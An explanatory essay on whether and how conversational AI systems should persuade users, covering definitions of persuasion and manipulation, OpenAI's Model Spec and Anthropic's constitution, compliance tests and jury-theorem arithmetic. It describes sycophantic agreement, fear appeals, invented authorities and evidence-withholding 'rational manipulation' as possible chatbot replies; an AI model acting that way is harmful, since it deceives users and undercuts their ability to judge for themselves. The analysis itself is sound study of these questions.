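# When AI systems should persuade their users

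## What counts as persuasion, and how does it differ from informing and manipulating?

Persuasion is communication aimed at changing what someone believes or does, by whatever means. Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude can persuade, since people ask them about medicine, politics and history and sometimes come away with different beliefs. Some people want the companies behind these systems to adopt a no-persuasion rule, under which an AI system informs its users but does not try to change their minds, so that they reach their own conclusions. Others object that an assistant that won't argue for what the evidence shows leaves people with errors it could have corrected, especially in news and education. It is hard to judge between these positions without knowing what each side counts as persuasion.

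Take a single conversation. A user tells a chatbot that a certain vaccine causes a certain disease, and puts her confidence in this at 70%. Suppose that the vaccine does not cause the disease and that good studies support this. The chatbot could respond in several ways:

- It agrees, and adds that many doctors privately think the same.
- It declines to discuss the matter and suggests that she ask a doctor.
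- It lists facts: how many people the studies followed, and how often the disease appeared among the vaccinated and the unvaccinated. It draws no conclusion.
- It argues that the claim is wrong. It offers the same figures as reasons, explains why an illness that follows an injection need not come from the injection, and asks where she thinks the argument fails.
- It frightens her, with a vivid account of a dying child and the remark that she would have to live with the guilt.

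Listing the facts is informing, because the system gives the user relevant information without aiming at a particular conclusion. Arguing from them is rational persuasion, which works by giving reasons and evidence the person can inspect and reject. Both replies may contain the same figures, and only their aim separates them. Frightening the user is manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. This is true even though the fear pushes her towards a true conclusion, and it would be true even if the reply contained no false sentences. Declining looks like none of these, though some people hold that every possible reply, including a refusal, influences the user.

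The reply that agrees is an example of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper largely from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, counts a reply as persuasive if it is likely to change or reinforce a belief. This reply can therefore be persuasive even though it seems to leave her mind unchanged. The invented doctors also make it deceptive, because the paper defines deception as the special case of manipulation that instils false beliefs in the listener.

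A reply can stir emotion without being manipulative. If the vaccine protects against a deadly illness, saying so gives the user a reason to take it, though it may also frighten her. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that sound deliberation includes relevant feelings. They borrow a distinction from bioethics between influence that bypasses reason, by working outside a person's awareness, and influence that counters reason, by stirring emotions or desires that she notices but that conflict with her considered judgement. The story of the dying child counters reason, because it stirs her emotions but gives her no evidence about whether the vaccine causes the disease.

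### Does persuasion need an intention?

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, use the term AI persuasion for any process in which an AI system changes what its users believe. Persuasion between people usually requires intent, but they deliberately leave it out of their definition because a system can change beliefs its designers never meant to affect, and it is hard to know whether to ascribe an intention to the software. Their example is LaMDA, a language model that Google trained for conversation. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer assigned to investigate whether LaMDA used discriminatory language, came to believe through his conversations with it that the model was sentient. Google did not intend LaMDA to convince him of this, but by Burtell and Woodside's definition LaMDA persuaded him.

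El-Sayed and colleagues mention the sender's intent when they describe rational persuasion in general, but leave it out of their definitions for AI outputs. Under those definitions, a text is persuasive if the system generates and communicates it in a manner likely to convince, and the kind of persuasion depends on the mechanism. Rationally persuasive outputs provide relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative outputs exploit cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresent information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. This approach is practical partly because a reviewer can apply it to a transcript without having to determine the system's intent.

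The philosopher McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, works from a textbook definition of persuasion by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe and draws four features from it. Persuasion is successful, because someone who tries and fails has only attempted to persuade. It is intentional, so a chance remark that changes your mind doesn't count. It is directional, so your attitude has to move the way the persuader wanted. And you have to change your attitude freely.

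| | Needs intent? | Needs success? | Includes manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burtell and Woodside | No | Yes | Yes, along with any other change of belief |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | No, for AI outputs | No, "likely to convince" is enough | Yes |
| McKenna | Yes | Yes | No |

The first column matters a good deal for a rule against persuasion. Suppose the user reads the bare list of facts and her confidence falls from 70% to 40%. If any change of belief is persuasion, the chatbot persuaded her, and the rule would forbid informing people whenever the information changed their beliefs. A definition that includes intent avoids this absurdity and gives developers a rule they can comply with. But a rule based on that definition would not have covered cases like Lemoine's, because nobody was trying to make him believe what he did. A developer who worries about such cases has to measure a chatbot's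 effects as well as restrict its aims.

Requiring persuasion to succeed is a mistake for a different reason. A chatbot that harangued every user and convinced none would comply with a rule against persuasion. It seems better to define persuasion by its aim and to count failed attempts. This doesn't require a theory of machine minds, because a reply has an aim, in the relevant sense, if the developer, the business deploying the system or the user instructed the system to push a conclusion, or if training rewarded replies for moving people towards it. Some cases will still be difficult, because training can reward such replies without anyone noticing.

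Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies where this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, interpret the ban as covering systems that no human intended to be manipulative, such as one that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, even though the word "purposefully" suggests that someone must intend the manipulation. The guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. They also place "lawful persuasion" outside the ban, so the Act does not target an open argument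 about vaccines.

### Coercion, indoctrination and the listener's side

McKenna uses freedom to distinguish persuasion from coercion, indoctrination and manipulation, which also influence a person through communication but circumvent that person's freedom. A chatbot that refused to book a user's medical appointment until she withdrew her claim would be coercing her. A chatbot that drilled a child in a single answer for a year, while keeping every contrary source out of reach, would be a fair example of indoctrination. McKenna admits to having no theory of freedom and relies mainly on the contrast with rational persuasion, in which the listener comes to appreciate the force of arguments, evidence or reasons.

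This usage puts manipulation outside persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues instead treat manipulation as one of two branches of persuasion, and leave coercion and exploitation outside. Neither usage is wrong, but the wider one exposes a common misunderstanding. Someone who says that AI should never persuade may be thinking of the frightening reply and have no objection to the reply that argues.

The philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas define rational persuasion more exactly, and McKenna adopts their definition as a starting point. A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude if A gets B to adopt it only by giving B reasons for it, B adopts it because she recognises at least some of those reasons, and A intends all of this. If the user, annoyed by the chatbot, does her own reading and changes her mind because of something she finds there, the chatbot has not rationally persuaded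 her, even though it prompted her to look, because she did not change her mind by recognising the reasons it gave.

A transcript therefore cannot prove that rational persuasion took place. McKenna notes that a message full of arguments may succeed only because its conclusion suits the listener's politics. Conversely, a video of a factory farm with hardly any narration may give viewers unstated moral reasons, and a viewer who changes her mind because of them responds rationally. McKenna therefore separates the kind of persuasion the speaker attempts from the rationality of the resulting change of mind.

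Real messages also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. They warn that someone who argues in terms the audience cannot understand is no longer persuading rationally, and has moved towards manipulation that looks like argument. The warning applies to chatbots because they can produce technical prose without limit. If the vaccine user gives in because she cannot follow the statistics, she has had no chance to inspect or reject the argument.

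### True reasons, withheld evidence

The examples of manipulation so far have involved fear, falsehood or incomprehension, but a harder case involves none of them. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (*Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*, 2023), Breakey imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice, and she knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as a reason to doubt her position. She thinks he would be mistaken to do so, and she avoids mentioning them. Everything she does say is accurate and relevant, and she sincerely believes her conclusion.

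Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and sets five conditions for it:

1. The speaker aims to persuade the listener of a thesis.
2. The speaker holds the thesis to be true and rationally justifiable.
3. The speaker knows of something true that the listener might take as important evidence against the thesis.
4. The speaker deliberately leaves it out, out of concern that it could mislead the listener into rejecting the thesis.
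5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

In the vaccine conversation, suppose the vaccine has a rare side effect unrelated to the disease the user is worried about. The chatbot argues well that the vaccine does not cause the disease, but doesn't mention the side effect because she would seize on it.

Breakey's objection rests on consent and autonomy. The listener agreed to an exchange of reasons and would want to decide using all the evidence she considers relevant. The speaker's method works only if she does not know about it, so it fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test". It also disrespects her epistemic autonomy, her capacity and standing to form beliefs through her own reasoning. She can listen to others and remain autonomous as long as she weighs what they tell her, but the speaker has secretly done part of the weighing for her. Finally, because people act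 on their beliefs, whoever curates a person's beliefs gains some control over that person's life.

Breakey allows that the importance of a true belief might justify persuading someone by omission in rare, urgent, high-stakes cases, but denies that good consequences ordinarily justify overriding a person's consent. A belief that depends on an omission is also fragile. When the user later reads about the side effect, she may drop the belief, and she will have less reason to trust whoever left it out. That she could have looked further is a weak defence, because a persuader normally comes across as frank and well informed, so she has no cue that anything is missing.

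The conditions permit a lot of ordinary argument. A speaker may put the strongest evidence first and leave out points that there isn't time for or that would waste time. Lawyers and salespeople may argue one side because everybody knows they are doing so. A scientist need not bring up pseudoscience, and teachers of young children may leave things out, since children have a weaker claim to autonomy and schooling should build up their reasoning over the years. Breakey is less sure about doctors, whose patients may expect them both to select information using their expertise and to disclose everything.

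A general-purpose chatbot is probably closer to the doctor than to the lawyer. Users ask it for information, and unless it says that it is arguing one side, they have little reason to expect it to leave things out. It also has less excuse than an op-ed writer to omit things for lack of space, because the conversation can continue for as long as the user likes. The five conditions are harder to apply to a chatbot, because four of them refer to the speaker's aims, beliefs, knowledge or choices. But El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the model features that contribute to persuasion, so a reviewer can flag a one-sided reply without settling whether the system "chose" to omit anything. The reviewer can also apply the sunlight test, by asking whether the argument would stop persuading the user if she saw what the system had left out.

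### Paternalism and epistemic benefit

Withholding evidence for the listener's own good is one form of epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with how someone inquires, without their consent, to improve their beliefs. The philosophers Alvin Goldman and Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij developed the idea with examples such as courts that keep a defendant's past misconduct from the jury. Breakey replies that jurors know about such rules and would accept them, which weakens the case for calling the rules paternalistic. Paternalistic measures also don't always manipulate, since a rule that compels speakers to be frank may improve people's beliefs without hiding anything.

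Epistemic paternalists appeal to epistemic benefit, a gain in how accurate, well calibrated or well supported someone's beliefs are. Accuracy is the easiest part to put a number on. The Brier score is the squared gap between a person's confidence in a claim and the truth, where the truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

score = (confidence − truth)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a person's confidence in a claim and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. A user who is 70% confident in a false claim about a vaccine scores 0.7² = 0.49. If a chatbot lowers her confidence to 40%, her score improves to 0.4² = 0.16. If the claim were true, the same 30-point shift would worsen her score from (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. An experiment that reports only how far an AI moved people therefore does not show whether it helped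 or harmed them.

Many questions have no settled answer, and the score can be extended to them. Write *p* for the probability that the evidence supports and *q* for the person's confidence. Her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

She cannot change the last term, which reflects the uncertainty of the question itself. The first term is smallest when her confidence matches the evidence, so a persuader can do harm by pushing her too far in the right direction. If the evidence supports 30% and a chatbot moves her from 40% to 5%, the first term grows from 0.01 to 0.0625.

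The Brier score does not depend on how the change came about. A user whom the chatbot scared into lowering her estimate to 40% gets the same 0.16 as one who lowered hers because she followed the argument, although only the second could explain her view to a sceptical friend or revise it sensibly when new evidence arrives.

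## What have AI developers told their models to do about changing minds?

In May 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the first draft of its *Model Spec*, a document describing how its models should act. It included a rule headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The assistant should "inform, not influence", while making users feel heard and respecting their opinions. If, in extreme cases, the facts clash with the aim of leaving people's views alone, the assistant should still present the facts, but acknowledge that users can ultimately believe whatever they want.

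OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), illustrated the rule with a user who asks whether the assistant knows that the Earth is flat. OpenAI recommends that the assistant acknowledge that some people believe this, report the scientific consensus that the Earth is roughly a sphere, and ask why the user brought it up. If the user then insists that the Earth is flat, the assistant should answer that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it isn't there to persuade. OpenAI considers it worse for the assistant to apologise, decline to agree, and call the flat Earth a misconception that goes against well-established scientific evidence.

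Neither reply gives the user a reason to think that the Earth is round. The worse one mentions evidence without describing any, and the recommended one drops the subject. OpenAI could have shown a reply pointing out that the Earth always casts a round shadow on the Moon and asking what shape other than a sphere would do that. The rule's wording seems to exclude such a reply, since the reply would aim to change the user's mind, but the example doesn't show whether the rule really does. OpenAI apparently noticed the difficulty. In a note beside the example, it asked for feedback on this principle in particular, because the principle raises questions about a model's responsibility to avoid reinforcing misinformation and about how to determine what is factual.

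OpenAI also acknowledged in the draft that information alone may influence people. For such cases, it referred back to its analogy of the assistant as a talented, high-integrity employee and the ChatGPT user as the manager. The employee suggests a change of course when a request conflicts with broader objectives, then respects the manager's decision. This analogy is odd for a no-persuasion rule, because a good employee who sees the manager about to make a mistake will normally argue against it at least once.

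The rule was also narrower than its heading suggests, because in practice it covered only persuasion that nobody had asked for. OpenAI listed it among the draft's defaults, which users and developers could override, and said the assistant should generally agree to present views from any point on the opinion spectrum.

### Objections to the first rule

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the rule "weird". "If information changes someone's mind, that is a feature," he wrote, and he saw no point in a model telling people that they may believe what they like. He also wanted the rule to give way when someone asks to have their mind changed. As written, the rule already allowed this, but he complained that several of the defaults worked like fixed rules in practice.

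The objection is stronger for the question about drug use that OpenAI used to illustrate its remark about influential information. As Mowshowitz describes the example, the user wants to know whether using fentanyl is bad. He found the recommended answer accurate but disingenuous, because it was a long-winded way of telling the user to stop without saying so directly. He would have the model say first that using fentanyl is bad, and then explain why. A reply that arranges facts to lead to one conclusion still pushes the user towards it, and the user can examine that push more easily if the reply states the conclusion.

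He also criticised a neighbouring default, "Assume an objective point of view", which told the assistant to have no personal opinions and no agenda to change the user's perspective, and to give the strongest reasoning for each significant view. Mowshowitz thought this equated objectivity with expressing no opinions, an approach that critics call "bothsidesism". That is a little unfair, because OpenAI also told the assistant to explain how much support each view has and to allocate attention accordingly. A model that followed this would not present two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Mowshowitz suspected, though, that what counted as support would end up depending on popular opinion.

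In his own rewrite of the defaults, the model gives uncertain opinions and advice only when someone asks for them. So he and OpenAI disagreed less about unrequested persuasion than about how plainly a model should answer questions.

OpenAI gave few reasons for the rule on changing minds. In commentary that Mowshowitz quotes, it expected the objectivity default to be the most contentious principle, because different parties would disagree about what is objective and true. This is a fair reason to hold back on disputed questions, but it doesn't explain why an assistant should stop arguing about the shape of the Earth after one sentence.

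### "Seek the truth together"

On 12 February 2025 OpenAI replaced the rule. The *Model Spec* (2025) has a chapter called "Seek the truth together", which opens with the principle "Don't have an agenda". Under this principle, the assistant must never try to steer the user, directly or indirectly, in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering could include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints, and refusing to engage with controversial topics. This time OpenAI states its reason, which is that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and personal identity.

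How much persuasion this forbids depends on what counts as an agenda. If an agenda means a commercial or political purpose, or a goal the model picked up in training, a chatbot without one may argue openly, with figures, that a vaccine does not cause a disease. But OpenAI goes on to say that the assistant should support the user's explorations "without attempting to influence or constrain their conclusions". If that wording forbids the chatbot's argument, as it appears to, little has changed since 2024.

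Other parts of the chapter favour the permissive reading. OpenAI now uses the flat Earth as an example of a factual question, and says that on such questions the assistant should rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as euthanasia, the assistant should generally give context without taking a stance, but it should clearly state that genocide and slavery are wrong. Where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective, it should answer plainly, "without resorting to false neutrality".

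OpenAI also tells its assistant to resist sycophancy. The factual content of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The assistant may empathise with why someone would hold a user's view, but should not change its own stance solely to agree. The rule against lying also covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. Together, these rules come close to a duty to correct errors. A chatbot that knew of good vaccine studies but didn't mention them, to avoid upsetting a user who believed the opposite of what they found, would probably break the rules against both sycophancy and lying.

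OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the post that accompanied the new edition, presents the chapter as a balance between not steering users with an agenda and, as people had asked, clarifying assumptions and giving critical feedback when appropriate. It also says the update "explicitly embraces intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions.

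One example shows how far OpenAI had moved. A user writes that taxes are bad and challenges the assistant to change their mind. OpenAI recommends a reply that argues for taxes, starting with the public services they pay for. The reply it marks as a violation tells the user that they're entitled to their opinion and that the assistant isn't there to convince them. Nine months earlier, OpenAI had recommended answering the flat-earther in almost those words, though the flat-earther hadn't asked for an argument. According to a comment on the new example, "most persuasion is permitted by request".

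### Who can switch the rules off

Objectivity, honesty and resistance to sycophancy are all "user-level" defaults in the February edition, so a user or a developer building a product on OpenAI's models can override them, but only with an explicit instruction. The principle that no topic is off limits is a weaker guideline that context alone can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published that March, defends requiring explicit instructions to override truthfulness and objectivity. It argues that these defaults shouldn't drift unnoticed, and that an explicit instruction keeps the shift transparent when a user wants a different factual stance.

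When a developer tells a model to take a side, the user may never find out. In an example from OpenAI, a developer tells the model to answer from the point of view of someone opposing affirmative action. A user then asks the model whether it believes in affirmative action, and the recommended reply is "No", followed by an argument. OpenAI concedes that the user may not know the developer has overridden the default, but says that it generally gives developers broad latitude and that some forms of intentional deception violate its usage policies.

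This is a large gap if the aim is to protect users' epistemic autonomy. The ban covers only the model's own agenda, but a business or campaign that deploys the model may well have one too, and its interest in changing minds is often easier to predict. The arrangement also seems to fail Breakey's sunlight test, since many users would discount the argument if they learned that someone had ordered it.

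The 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* narrows the gap. It keeps the ban on agendas and adds "red-line principles", including that OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for targeted or scaled manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. In ChatGPT, the assistant must not let third-party customization introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. However, the edition keeps the affirmative action example, and OpenAI encourages but does not require developers to follow the ChatGPT commitments in their own products. By March 2026, OpenAI had also committed never to use ChatGPT's system messages, the hidden instructions that it can add to a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity.

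### A partial return of the no-persuasion rule

The October edition also contains a sentence that the February one lacks, in which OpenAI says the assistant may explain that certain theories or practices have no supporting factual evidence, but should not offer blanket condemnation or "try to persuade the user". This sentence directly follows the instruction to give straightforward answers where there is no valid opposing perspective. So the assistant should now give the flat-earther a plain answer, and may say that the theory has no evidence behind it, but should not try to change their mind.

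A survey may have contributed to this. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible replies to prompts on value-laden subjects. Researchers had a reasoning model rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and agreement on objectivity was high. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI said it would change the Model Spec in response. It also cautioned that participants judged individual replies and may not have considered wider dangers, such as targeted political persuasion at scale. The results are evidence of which replies people prefer, not of which replies leave them with accurate beliefs.

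The new sentence is hard to reconcile with the rest of the edition. OpenAI now bans white lies told to make someone feel better, some of which the February edition had allowed. It also wants the assistant to be a "firm sounding board" that isn't afraid to disagree respectfully with users or challenge their thinking, and it is difficult to challenge a person's thinking without trying to change it. Perhaps OpenAI means that the assistant should state its disagreement, give its reasons, and then stop pressing. That would be a workable rule about persistence, and much better than a ban on aiming to persuade, but OpenAI does not put it that way.

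### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. It lets Claude try to change minds, but asks it to influence beliefs and actions only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making well-reasoned arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic thus draws the line between rational persuasion and manipulation, whereas OpenAI's first draft drew it between informing and persuading. Claude could therefore argue with the user who blames a vaccine for a disease, but could not use the story of the dying child. The constitution also includes a check similar to Breakey's sunlight test, treating influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong.

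Anthropic allows Claude to argue, but wants it to be wary of actively promoting its own views, to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, and to respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning, partly because Claude talks to so many people at once. On contested political topics, Claude should by default give balanced information in neutral language and not volunteer its opinions. Businesses that deploy Claude can adjust this default within limits.

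Yet Anthropic also condemns "epistemic cowardice", giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people. The reply OpenAI recommends in the flat-earth example comes close to this. The assistant has already reported the consensus, so it hasn't hidden anything, but when the user pushes back, it replaces its answer with a remark about everyone's right to their beliefs.

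These instructions can conflict in two places. The first is in politics, where a model that declines to say which tax policy it favours might be showing professional reserve or might be avoiding the question. Anthropic asks for reserve mainly on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and for plain statements where the evidence is clear. But many political arguments contain both kinds of question. Whether a higher minimum wage would be good for the poor, for example, is a question about employment effects as well as fairness, and Claude would have to separate the two before it could tell which instruction applied.

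The other conflict is between arguing from evidence and not promoting one's own views. When Claude says that the evidence shows a vaccine to be safe, it is also reporting its own view, because it can't know what the evidence shows without assessing it. A reasonable interpretation of being wary about its own views is that Claude should give its grounds along with its conclusion, so that the user can disagree with the assessment, and should be slower to raise subjects the user hasn't brought up. It wouldn't be sensible for Claude to stay silent about every conclusion it has drawn.

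These worries mostly don't apply to persuasive essays that users request. Anthropic's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions. When a user asks for a one-sided essay, both parties understand that it need not express Claude's view, so writing it is not lying, and Claude may add a note saying so. OpenAI reaches a similar result by giving weight to the user's instruction. In both approaches, a rule about honesty towards the user does not protect readers who never saw the request, and the essay can mislead them if the user posts it under another name. Anthropic leaves such cases to its guidance on avoiding harm, and OpenAI leaves them to its usage policies and its rules against harmful use.

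### Do models follow the rules?

Published rules show what developers intend, but models do not always follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts drawn from behaviour documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An automated pipeline turned each rule into test cases, and language models judged the answers. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, followed the rules 79% of the time on average. It scored lower on avoiding political manipulation, but OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions and avoiding judgemental refusals. *SpecEval* suggests that OpenAI's turn towards intellectual freedom may explain these stronger results. If so, the change may have made the models more willing to present every side without making them better at refusing to help manipulate people, though the study's design cannot establish the cause.

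OpenAI's own test is more recent. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, wrote 596 prompts with the help of AI models to cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Each prompt came with a short rubric describing what compliance would look like. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's reasoning models, graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if the median grade was 6 or 7. The overall compliance rates were:

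| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Part of the rise in scores since GPT-4o reflects changes in the rules, because OpenAI trained the older models on older editions. The highest-scoring model was also the grader and could have favoured its own style of answer, although Guo and Wolfe had people check the rubrics. They advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise.

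The test is even less informative about persuasion. It has fewer than three prompts per clause on average, and the prompts cover everything from formatting to dangerous requests. Guo and Wolfe used short, everyday scenarios with no attempts to trick the model, and they list longer conversations among their next steps. A model could pass by presenting both sides of a tax debate in one reply and still wear a user down over forty replies. One especially relevant reason OpenAI gives for continuing failures is that a model can produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in situations the training did not cover.

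The LaMDA case suggested that developers need to measure a model's effects as well as set rules about its aims, but OpenAI has cut back on this measurement. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company said it would stop assessing its models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. It would rely instead on terms of service that restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release. Monitoring can catch a campaign that breaks the terms, but it is less likely to catch a model that shifts opinions when no customer has asked it to, because that may not violate the terms.

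Outsiders cannot easily fill in what developers leave out, since they don't see most of the training or the internal tests. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan argues that developers should describe how they get their models to follow these documents and report how closely the models follow them. For a rule about persuasion, a useful report would give separate results for that rule and include long conversations with users who hold false beliefs and push back.

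## Why might an AI refrain from persuading people even when it is right?

OpenAI defends restraint by appealing to users' autonomy, and Anthropic points to the number of people Claude talks to. Philosophers have developed both reasons further, and other writers worry about who controls AI systems and how people behave when talking to them. None of these arguments depends on the AI being unreliable, so they would apply even to a system whose conclusions were nearly always true.

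### Respect for the user's own judgement

The philosopher George Tsai argued in "Rational Persuasion as Paternalism" (2014) that giving someone good reasons can be disrespectful. McKenna retells one of his examples. Claire is deciding whether to go to law school or to study philosophy at graduate school, and her father, Peter, bombards her with arguments for law school. The arguments may be good, and Claire may be entirely rational if she accepts them. Tsai thinks that Peter fails to respect her all the same. Applied to chatbots, his reasoning goes roughly like this:

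1. People who press reasons on someone who hasn't asked for them often do so out of distrust. They doubt that she would find the reasons, or weigh them properly, by herself.
2. Their intervention puts pressure on her beyond the force of the reasons, and it can cut short her own thinking.
3. Acting on that distrust, or crowding out someone's thinking, is disrespectful even when the reasons are good.
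4. An AI that argues unasked treats its users in the same way.
5. So an AI has a reason not to argue unasked, even when it is right.

The second premise depends on Tsai's distinction between the pressure of reasons and the pressure a person exerts by giving them. Claire has to work out what she wants from her life. If her father, Peter, steps in too early, she ends up thinking partly about him, and the decision is less her own.

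McKenna adds the case of Craig, who has a chronic illness and a doctor who is keen on assistive devices. The doctor argues at length for a particular device, but he doesn't have the illness, so he can't say much about the device's cost or inconvenience, or how it would fit into Craig's life. Craig would be rational to accept the arguments, but McKenna thinks the doctor disrespects his autonomy by pressing them. On this view, showing that someone would be rational to agree doesn't show that it is permissible to persuade them.

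The fourth premise is the weakest. Peter is Claire's father, and Craig's doctor decides which treatments Craig can have. A chatbot normally has no such power over its users, who can close the window without offending anyone. It is also unclear whether a chatbot distrusts anybody, although a company that trains its chatbot to correct users unasked has decided in advance that they need correcting. A chatbot is more like Craig's doctor in that it usually knows very little about how a user lives.

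John Stuart Mill would have rejected the third premise, at least as a general rule. In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of letting people run their own lives, he held that a man's own good does not justify compelling him but is a good reason for remonstrating or reasoning with him. Considerations to aid his judgement may be offered to him, "even obtruded on him", as long as he remains the final judge. A chatbot that argues openly and then leaves the decision to the user stays within Mill's limits.

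Epistemic paternalists, such as Goldman in a 1991 article and Ahlstrom-Vij in a 2013 book, go further than Mill. Ahlstrom-Vij starts from evidence that people are overconfident about their reasoning, and so won't reliably seek the corrections they need. He would allow interference, roughly, when the evidence makes it very likely that everyone affected will end up with better beliefs and moral and practical considerations don't count against it. If a court may hide evidence from jurors to improve their verdict, it should be easier to justify showing people evidence they are free to reject.

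This reply works well for the user who thinks that a vaccine causes a disease. Good studies address her question, and hearing about them will very probably make her beliefs more accurate. The reply is much weaker in Claire's case, because whether law school is right for her depends largely on what she cares about, and it is hard to say what would count as correcting her.

Silence can also be disrespectful. If a friend thinks you are wrong about a vaccine but says nothing because he doubts you could cope with disagreement, he shows as little faith in your judgement as Peter shows in Claire's.

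But paternalists can take their reasoning too far. The philosopher Stephen John argues that it is sometimes acceptable for scientists to be less than fully honest if this helps well-established claims gain acceptance. For example, a climate scientist might give a policymaker a spuriously precise estimate if the policymaker would ignore an honest one as too complex. McKenna objects that this could be justified only when the stakes are as high as they are with climate change. It may also backfire, since John himself says that people often reject science because they suspect scientists of serving their own interests. A developer that cared only about giving its users true beliefs would face the same temptation and the same risk. The paternalists' reply therefore supports open argument much better than it supports being less than fully honest.

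### Shared mistakes

Peter argues with one daughter. A popular chatbot can put the same case to millions of people, and if the case is wrong, they may all go wrong together. The worry draws on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785, now known as the jury theorem. It concerns groups that vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. If each member is more likely than not to be right, and the members make their mistakes independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The argument against persuasion is then:

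1. A large group of people who judge independently can be right far more often than any of its members.
2. An AI that persuades many of them gives them the same mistakes.
3. So even a very accurate AI can make the group's verdict worse while making each member's judgement better.
4. So an AI has a reason not to persuade people on questions that they settle together, even if it is nearly always right.

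Take 1,001 people who each have a 60% chance of being right. The majority is wrong only if 500 or fewer of them are right, and the probability of that is

Σ C(1001, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(1001 − *k*), summed from *k* = 0 to *k* = 500

where C(1001, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 1,001. This comes to about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, or less than one in ten billion. Now suppose that all of them adopt the conclusion of a single AI system that is right 95% of the time. Each person improves a great deal, from 60% to 95%. But they are now right or wrong together, so the majority is wrong 5% of the time.

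The damage starts long before everybody follows the AI. Suppose that 300 people follow it and the other 701 judge for themselves. When the AI is wrong, only about 421 people (60% of the 701) are right, well short of the 501 needed for a majority. The group still fails about 5% of the time, although the average person's accuracy has risen only to 70%. If a share *f* of the group follows the AI, the rest can outvote its mistakes only if (1 − *f*) × 0.6 is more than a half, so fewer than about one person in six can follow it.

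All of this assumes that people make their mistakes independently, but they read the same newspapers, trust the same friends and fall for the same fallacies. Suppose that a common misconception cuts everyone's chance of being right to 40% on a third of questions, while the chance is 70% on the others. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority is almost certain to be wrong on the questions with a misconception and right on the others, so it is wrong a third of the time. If everyone followed the AI instead, the majority would be wrong 5% of the time.

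The argument also equates persuasion with obedience, but people can reject the reasons an AI gives them. Suppose everyone accepts the AI's conclusion when it is right, and each person has an independent 55% chance of spotting the flaw when it is wrong. The majority will then be right on more than 99.9% of the questions the AI gets wrong.

| | Each person is right | The majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
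| Everyone judges independently | 60% | Less than 1 time in 10 billion |
| 300 follow the AI, 701 judge independently | 70% on average | 5% |
| Everyone follows the AI | 95% | 5% |
| Nobody follows the AI, but people share misconceptions | 60% | 33% |
| Everyone hears the AI and has a 55% chance of spotting its mistakes | 98% | About 1 time in 26,000 |

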